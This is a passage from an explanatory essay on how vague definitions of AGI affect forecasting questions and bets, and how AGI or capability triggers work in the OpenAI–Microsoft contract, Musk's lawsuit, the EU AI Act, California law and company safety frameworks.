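Metaculus avoids much of the vagueness by writing **resolution criteria**, the rules for declaring a question answered. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about a single system that meets four criteria. An earlier version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called such a system AGI. It lists these criteria, which a typical college-educated person should be able to meet easily:

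1. **Conversation.** The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner contest.
2. **Language.** It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If the last word were "small", it would mean the suitcase.
3. **Mathematics.** It matches a 75th-percentile student on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It works from images of the pages, and its training data include fewer than ten SAT exams.
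4. **A video game.** It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so a developer can't meet the criteria by bundling four separate programs. For instance, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what is happening in the game.

In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick said that AI had met three of the four conditions. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, leaving only the video game.

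This is a reasonable summary of what AI can do, but it doesn't satisfy the rules, because Mollick named three different models and the question requires a single system. A newer model could presumably do everything those three did, but someone would have to demonstrate that. The SAT criterion may also be harder to meet than it looks, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams.

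The Turing test is a bigger obstacle. Metaculus' administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, whereas GPT-4.5 mostly made small talk with students and online volunteers. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* rates the Turing test as the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so someone would have to organise an equivalent test and persuade Metaculus to accept it as equivalent.

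The game may be the easiest remaining requirement to meet. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so it might well learn an old Atari game too, though *Montezuma's Revenge* also demands good timing. But AI companies gain little from running that test, and a forecasting question can stay open for years because nobody has checked the last requirement.

A confident and credible statement by the developers can also settle the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be long before the vote.

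This rule may explain why, on 26 October 2026, Metaculus' users put a 25% chance on dates before 23 September 2026, even though those dates had already passed. Some users may believe that a qualifying system already exists and that a ruling will eventually confirm it. Others may not have updated their predictions.

Fixed criteria do let readers see when expectations change and when forecasts are wrong. The median forecast was October 2027 in October 2025, moved to June 2028 on Metaculus by June 2026, and moved to September 2027 by late October. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than users had expected in early 2020, but the question was still open after that month.

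The question about the first "general" system sets a higher standard. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies Metaculus' rules, describes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can exchange text, images and audio files. Its criteria only have to be achievable by some humans. Manifold's traders have put the expected date in 2036, compared with Metaculus' median of November 2030. An expected date is an average, so a small chance of a very late arrival can make it years later than the median.

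Even these stricter rules may not capture what people mean by AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling the system that meets the rules AGI. The market had only seven traders, so the figure means little. The worry is that a rigid model that can't develop truly new abilities could pass every test on the list.

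### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor avoided the word AGI and bet on a Turing test. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

The two men specified many of the details that Turing had left open. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges in each trial each conduct a two-hour typed interview with the computer and with each of three people. The judges then say which candidates they think are human and rank all four by how human they seem. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must match or beat those of two of the three people. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell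 Kapor?* quotes a further rule that each session must include at least three trials.

No published experiment comes close to this. Even the long Finnish games lasted less than two hours, and their judges did not rank the machine against several people. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that, after the chatbot Eugene Goostman's supposed pass, Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

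The bet was still undecided in September 2025, when Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance of a machine passing before 2030 at 85%. Two months earlier, Manifold's traders had given Kurzweil only a 60% chance of winning. The two questions differ slightly, because the Manifold market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that he has won. Traders who expected a capable machine might still have doubted that anyone would organise the test in time.

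The rules should produce a clear winner, which few arguments about AGI do. But we would learn little about machine intelligence if Kapor won because nobody staged the interviews, or because developers saw no point in training a model to make human mistakes for two hours.

### An average of three definitions

A forecaster who hasn't chosen a definition of AGI can still estimate the chance of it arriving by 2030. If she is unsure which of three definitions is right, for example, she can estimate the chance under each and take a weighted average.

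| What "AGI" might mean | Weight | Chance by 2030 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches an average graduate on a wide range of written exams | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Does most paid desk work without help | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as people do | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **49%** |

Her forecast is 49%, but she doesn't think any of the three events has a 49% chance. An employer interested in desk work needs the 40% figure, and a researcher interested in efficient learning needs the 10% figure. Someone who hears only the total will overestimate both chances.

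The total can also change without any change in her expectations about machines. If a philosopher persuades her that efficient learning matters most, she might change the weights to 20%, 30% and 50%, which would lower her forecast to 14% + 12% + 5% = 31%. A newspaper could then wrongly report that she has become more pessimistic about AI progress.

No one can properly check her forecast either. If a machine meets only the first definition by 2030, it isn't clear whether the event she predicted has happened. Surveys that don't define AGI can have the same problem, because respondents may have different meanings in mind and the published figure combines their answers.

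The average would be useful to someone betting on whether most newspapers will say in 2030 that AGI has arrived, if her weights reflected how journalists were likely to use the term. She would then be forecasting how people use the term as much as what machines can do.

### Three remedies

Forecasters can predict specific capabilities instead of AGI. Metaculus users expect the best score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027 to be 96.5%, with a 50% chance that it falls between 94.4% and 98.3%. This forecast is clear and easy to check, but few people need to know the answer. Sarma and colleagues suggest more useful signs for governments to watch, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

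Forecasters may choose a measure that doesn't represent the ability people care about, so they could predict a benchmark correctly and still be wrong about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in real work. He reports that at an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. His data come from OpenAI and Google, and he says that Anthropic hasn't released figures of similar quality, so the trend may differ there.

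Some specific events are also hard to observe. The Automated Coder exists when a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI tools, but no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess which it would keep.

Another remedy is to publish forecasts for several definitions side by side, as AI Impacts does. Readers can then choose the event that matters to them and see where the answers are inconsistent. The 56-year gap would not have appeared if AI Impacts had asked only about HLMI. The drawback is that people can accurately quote whichever date suits them, so an investor can cite 2042 and a sceptic 2098 from the same survey.

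Forecasters can reduce this problem by explaining how their dates are related. Alexander gives 2034 as his median for AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He separately estimates a 25% chance that AI will actually do half of them less than three years after that, and a 50% chance that it will do so in less than ten. Readers can see that he expects slow adoption to cause a delay, and they can disagree with one estimate while accepting the other.

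The last remedy is to let a panel of judges decide. Judges can reject a system that passes every test through some trick, and they don't need a complete list of tasks in advance. But forecasters then have to predict how the judges will rule as well as what the machines will be able to do. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* refused to bet more because the outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom he considered biased.

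Choosing independent judges would address that complaint, but they might still disagree about what AGI means. Cybernews gave the 103 researchers it surveyed a definition, but 22.3% said AGI already existed, while most of the others put it in the future. A majority rule would produce a clear "not yet" here, but the date of a later "yes" would depend partly on who was on the panel.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question has this difficulty over a much longer period, because it counts AGI as having arrived when most of the institute's panellists agree that it has. By 2050 many of today's panellists will have retired. Their successors may be used to far more capable machines and expect more of a system before calling it AGI.

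## What the unclear definition does to contracts, laws and safety rules

An unclear definition of AGI can leave a forecaster's bet unsettled. It can do more damage in a contract, law or company policy, where AGI may be a **trigger**, a stated condition that changes what someone must or may do once it is met.

### What a trigger needs

A trigger for AI needs something observable, a named party who decides, resistance to manipulation, and enough warning to act. A flood evacuation rule can meet all four requirements. Suppose a town agrees to evacuate when the river reaches four metres at a gauge upstream. Anyone can read the gauge, and the mayor gives the order, so residents don't have to argue about whose reading counts. Nobody can easily change the height of the river, and the water takes six hours to arrive, which leaves enough time to get out.

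Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie triggers to observable indicators and to use different evidence for different decisions. For example, evidence that a model helps attackers more than defenders might trigger new security measures, while actual job losses might trigger changes in workforce policy. A government that waited for "AGI" before doing either would probably mistime at least one of them.

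The costs of acting too early and too late are rarely equal. Suppose a safety rule delays the release of any model that could run a devastating cyberattack. A false alarm costs the developer sales and deprives users of a good product, while a missed danger may cost far more. If *E* is the cost of acting too early, *L* the cost of acting too late, and *p* the chance that the model is dangerous, delay is worthwhile when

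*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *E*, or equivalently when *p* > *E* ÷ (*E* + *L*).

If a false alarm costs $1 billion and a missed danger costs $19 billion, the developer should delay once the chance of danger exceeds 5%. A good safety trigger will therefore often call for a delay before anyone is sure the danger is real.

In a contract, one side's loss is often the other's gain. If a licence ends a year early, the customer loses a year of access to technology that the owner can sell elsewhere. The two sides want different end dates, so they have reason to prefer different definitions.

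### The clause that left AGI to OpenAI's board

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to raise some of it by licensing "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what the companies later said about this arrangement. Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, this limit was meant to prevent one profit-driven company from having sole control of a technology that might change the world.

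The decision belonged to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. When VentureBeat examined the arrangement in 2023, the board had six members, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Helen Toner. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific but that he saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a possible "big dispute", however, because Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

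The clause left the decision to the directors but gave them few observable criteria. They had only the charter's definition, which doesn't specify whether "most economically valuable work" refers to tasks, hours or wages. They also had reasons to lean either way, because declaring AGI would free OpenAI's best technology from the licence but might alienate the company that was paying for the computers. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, considered the rule that most directors should hold no equity in OpenAI a safeguard. The rule would reduce the temptation to decide for personal profit, but it wouldn't make the definition clearer.

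### A test of $100 billion

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, it and OpenAI added a definition of "Sufficient AGI" to their contract. As The Decoder describes it, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its AI could generate the maximum profits OpenAI had promised investors. Microsoft's maximum was $92 billion at the time. Willison quotes a later press report that put the total for OpenAI's earliest investors at about $100 billion and said AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn that much. The companies had not published the contract, so outsiders could not tell exactly how the new test fitted with the old clause.

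OpenAI only needed systems *capable* of earning the profits, so someone would have to forecast what those systems would earn. That makes the threshold harder to check than it looks, even if a sum of money is easier to observe than general intelligence. A system that could earn $10 billion a year would reach $100 billion in ten years, but not if a competitor undercut it after three. Two accountants could agree on everything the system could do and still disagree about whether it qualified, because they expected different competition.

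Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, which prevented OpenAI from choosing one that favored it. Microsoft could also delay the result by objecting to every method. Both companies would have had some warning, because they could watch revenue grow.

Profit is also poor evidence of generality. Apple has earned about $100 billion in a single year, mostly from phones and services, and a narrow program that designed profitable drugs might earn as much. The test makes more sense as a way to protect investors. It let them collect what OpenAI had promised them before the company could take its best technology elsewhere, whether or not that technology was intelligent.

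By 2025 the clause was causing conflict. Altman suggested that AGI was close, while Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed such talk as hype. Nadella preferred to test for AGI by whether the world economy was growing 10% a year, which would double output in a little over seven years. Independent statisticians measure output, and no AI company could easily falsify their figures. However, the test would give no warning of AGI, because adoption is so slow.

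OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to a restructuring, and Microsoft used its veto to press for the clause's removal. One compromise under discussion would have replaced "AGI" with "artificial superintelligence", which would have set a later threshold but not one that was easier to recognise.

### An independent panel

The companies reached a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but, as OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several rights depended on it:

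- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive sale of access to its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even for models built after AGI.

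The last of these changes limited the damage from a dispute, because Microsoft would keep access to the most valuable models for years whatever the panel decided. Under the older terms, it risked losing that access on the day OpenAI's board voted that the company had reached AGI.

Large sums still depended on the verdict. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at roughly 20% of revenue. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, each year's delay would be worth about $10 billion to Microsoft. Microsoft would indirectly bear about $2.7 billion of that through its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI, but it would still have a strong reason to want a late verdict.

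The panel was a better judge than a board with an interest in the result. But Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. In a joint statement of February 2026, quoted by Willison, the companies said "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, so a written definition evidently existed. Experts who applied it could still have disagreed, as the researchers in the Cybernews poll did about a shared definition. The companies would also have needed a rule for choosing the panel, since they could often have guessed an expert's vote from his published views on AGI.

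### Fixed dates

The clause lasted six more months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032. OpenAI would pay a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments would be subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison reads this phrase as the end of the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause was gone.

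According to The Decoder, the contract also changed because OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break the existing terms. Still, both companies presented predictability as an advantage of the new terms, and dates are much more predictable than a panel's judgement about AGI.

| Version | Observable condition | Who decides | Resistance to manipulation | Warning |
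|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019: AGI | Weak, because the definition is vague | OpenAI's board | Weak, because OpenAI has an interest in the result | None guaranteed |
| 2023: ability to earn about $100 billion | Partial, because it needs a profit forecast | OpenAI's board, with a method Microsoft approves | Better, but Microsoft can object | Some, from rising revenue |
| October 2025: verified AGI | Unclear to outsiders | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Better, if the experts are independent | Little, though later dates limit the losses |
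| April 2026: fixed dates | Strong | No one needs to | Strong | Years |

The dates meet all four needs because they no longer depend on what machines can do. If the October terms had still been in force in September, Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era," made to reporters, would have raised the question of whether OpenAI had made a formal declaration, and lawyers might have had to study the remark.

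But the original clause was also meant to reserve AGI for humanity's benefit, and no term in the announcement does that. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for about four more years. OpenAI can license it to others too, so Microsoft won't have sole control. The companies solved their commercial problem by no longer trying to treat AGI differently from other products.

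### Musk's claim about GPT-4

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board, asked a court to rule that AGI had arrived. In *Complaint*, filed in San Francisco on 29 February, Musk (2024) alleged that GPT-4 was AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. He sought a similar ruling on Q*, a model in development.

Musk's evidence consisted mainly of exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of a graduate school admissions test, and had got 77% on an advanced exam for wine waiters. Musk also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of an AGI system. That quotation supports his case less than it seems to, because an incomplete version of an AGI system may not yet be AGI.

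GPT-4 would have counted as the lowest level of AGI on DeepMind's scale but fell far short of AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so a judge would have had to choose a definition before weighing the evidence. The natural choice was the definition in OpenAI's charter, but exam results don't show that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as that definition requires.

Another difficulty was that the licence left OpenAI's board to decide when AGI existed. Musk argued that the directors could not decide this independently. The board had fired Altman on 17 November 2023, Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors resigned. Musk alleged that Altman picked the new directors with Microsoft's approval and that they lacked substantial expertise in AI. His allegations point to a real weakness in the clause, because the board that had to make the decision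 also governed the company that would gain or lose from it.

The suit ended without a ruling. Musk withdrew it on 11 June 2024, the day before a judge was due to hear arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024). He kept the right to sue again and filed a new suit in federal court that August. In the new complaint, which HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* reprints in part, he asked the court to declare that GPT-4, two later versions and other next-generation models were AGI.

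When the case went to trial in spring 2026, the jury had only two claims to consider, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed both claims, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whether GPT-4 was AGI.

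### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter also contains a different kind of trigger. The company feared that developers racing to build AGI would neglect safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

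This condition gives OpenAI some warning, because it depends on a forecast and can be met before AGI exists. But nobody can observe a probability directly. Suppose a forecaster gives a rival a 60% chance of building, within two years, an AI that does most desk work, and a 15% chance of building one that learns as efficiently as people. OpenAI should assist the rival if the first AI counts as AGI, and keep competing if only the second does. The condition is realistic, since Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years.

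OpenAI names nobody to make the forecast or to judge whether the rival is safety-conscious. In practice its own leaders would do both, and answering yes to both would mean giving up a very valuable race. They could avoid that by saying that the rival was too careless or that OpenAI was ahead. A rival might also exaggerate its progress in the hope of getting help.

Willison found in April 2026 that OpenAI's charter had not changed since at least March 2019, so the promise was still a published commitment then. But the charter is a statement of principles, not a contract with a rival, and the phrase "case-by-case agreements" leaves OpenAI free to reject any particular terms. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current account of its governance, repeats the mission but no longer says that the board determines when AGI has arrived. The promise would be easier to enforce if it named an independent forecaster,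 listed the eligible rivals and set a date for each review, though companies might hesitate to agree to such definite terms.

### Counting operations

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these problems by choosing a measurable trigger. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has the high-impact capabilities that qualify it for this label if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

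A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of words in the training text. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models Jones and Bergen tested, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

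A developer could stay just below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, 4% under the threshold, and the model might still be more capable than one above it if its developer had better data or methods. This mismatch between operations and ability tends to grow with time. If improved methods halve the operations needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 takes 10²⁵ in 2026 and half that in 2027. The threshold then no longer covers new models with that ability, but it still covers older, weaker ones.

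Models also use computing power after training, when they reason through a task. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness varied widely with the amount of reasoning the testers allowed. A count of training operations could not have captured this variation, because the model's training was the same each time.

European lawmakers anticipated some of this. The European Commission can place a model below the compute threshold in the stricter class because of its abilities or reach, and it can change the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, and they usually plan their computing budgets before training starts. Compute is therefore easy to observe and gives early warning, and the Commission can correct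 mistakes. Crossing the threshold is a useful sign that a model needs a closer look, but it is weak evidence of what that model can do.

### Counting revenue

Some American states add a revenue threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier models places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois has chosen the same dollar figure.

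Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of rules meant for large ones. But revenue measures a developer's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its model. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train a very powerful model and still fall below the threshold. The threshold also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that grew from $100 million to $3 billion in one year would stay below it for that whole year.

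The stricter rules could also cover a model that poses little danger. A large retailer might train a warehouse-management model above the compute line, and it would meet the revenue condition because it sells groceries. Requiring both conditions keeps rich companies with small models out of the stricter rules, but it also exempts a company with a dangerous model but little revenue.

### Company safety thresholds

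AI companies have tied some safety rules directly to dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This threshold is a much clearer guide to when to worry than "AGI" is, and a model could meet it while failing at simple household tasks.

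Some of the wording is still vague, so testers have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended those systems must be. They also have to try hard enough to bring out what the model can do, since a poor harness may hide a dangerous ability.

Anthropic's trigger for AI research is based on a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. A 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy measured that pace by effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in how well developers use it. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, which means growth of about 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year.

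This is a definite number, but it could mislead in either direction. Companies might reach 1,000-fold growth mostly by spending far more on chips, with little help from AI systems that do research. Or AI might double what each research team achieves while a shortage of chips limits total growth. Someone would have to estimate how much of the growth was due to AI, and reasonable people could disagree about the estimate.

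The doubling has to be "sustained", but a company that waits six months to make sure it isn't a brief burst will have seen a year's worth of normal progress by then. Anthropic's policy allowed it to act on a projection instead, but a projection is easier to dispute than a measurement.

In both cases the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and faces the consequences if its model crosses the threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares definitions by their content and by who wrote them, who certifies the result and who can revise them. By these criteria, a technically sound threshold can still be a poor public standard because the firm it regulates wrote it. Outside evaluators would help, but they need access to information that companies may want to keep secret. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI laboratories are best placed to measure how much AI is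 speeding up their own research, but that each may be reluctant to share the figures because of competition and fear of regulation.

### Official uses of AGI and superintelligence

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law imposes duties that depend on whether a system counts as AGI. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. GPT-4 met that definition in 2023, so the definition sets a much lower standard than most definitions of AGI.

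The American defence authorization act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up, by 1 April 2026, a committee on the future of AI whose subjects include AGI. Because the deadline was a calendar date, officials could set up the committee without deciding whether AGI existed.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closer to a legal threshold by defining "artificial superintelligence". The conditions in its definition include the ability to work autonomously for long stretches and to match or exceed human performance across most domains. Many researchers would call a machine that only matched people AGI, so the bill's definition of superintelligence overlaps with what they mean by AGI.

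In September 2026 "superintelligence" appeared in the names of two official arrangements. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Companies can adopt all of these without deciding whether any system is superintelligent. The United States also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese government's statement called an AI dialogue. The two governments can meet without agreeing on a name, but using different terms would be unsafe in a treaty that required both to stop training superintelligence.

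### The case for vague wording

Vague terms help people reach agreements. In 2019 OpenAI and Microsoft would have found it very hard to write a precise test for a technology that neither knew how to build. A long negotiation over a remote event might have prevented the deal, and any test they agreed on might have become outdated. If they had chosen the Turing test, for instance, Microsoft could have lost its rights because a model learned to use slang and make spelling mistakes.

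A vague clause can also adapt to facts that nobody foresaw. A board applying the word "AGI" could have taken uneven abilities into account, which a fixed list of exams would not have allowed. Lawyers similarly use standards such as "reasonable care" because no legislature could list every careless act in advance.

Courts, however, have applied the reasonable care standard to thousands of accidents, so a driver or a doctor can learn roughly what it requires from earlier decisions. There would be no earlier decisions to guide the first dispute over whether AGI has arrived, which might also be the only one that mattered, so the parties would learn what their clause meant only after billions of dollars already depended on the answer.

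Vagueness also gives each side something to bargain with. OpenAI could refuse to give up the clause while Altman spoke of AGI as near, and Microsoft could withhold its consent to the restructuring. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that without a shared rule, interested parties can promote whatever threshold suits them. It proposes that public institutions be able to challenge, certify and revise companies' definitions.

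The European approach to compute is a workable compromise between a vague aim and a rigid rule. Lawmakers named a broad concern, "high-impact capabilities", attached a compute threshold that developers can check, and gave the Commission power to correct or override it. A contract could similarly combine a broad purpose, a measurable test, an independent judge and a final date that applies if the judge can't decide. The October 2025 agreement had an outside panel and final dates for some of the rights, but the public never learned what criteria the panel was supposed to apply.
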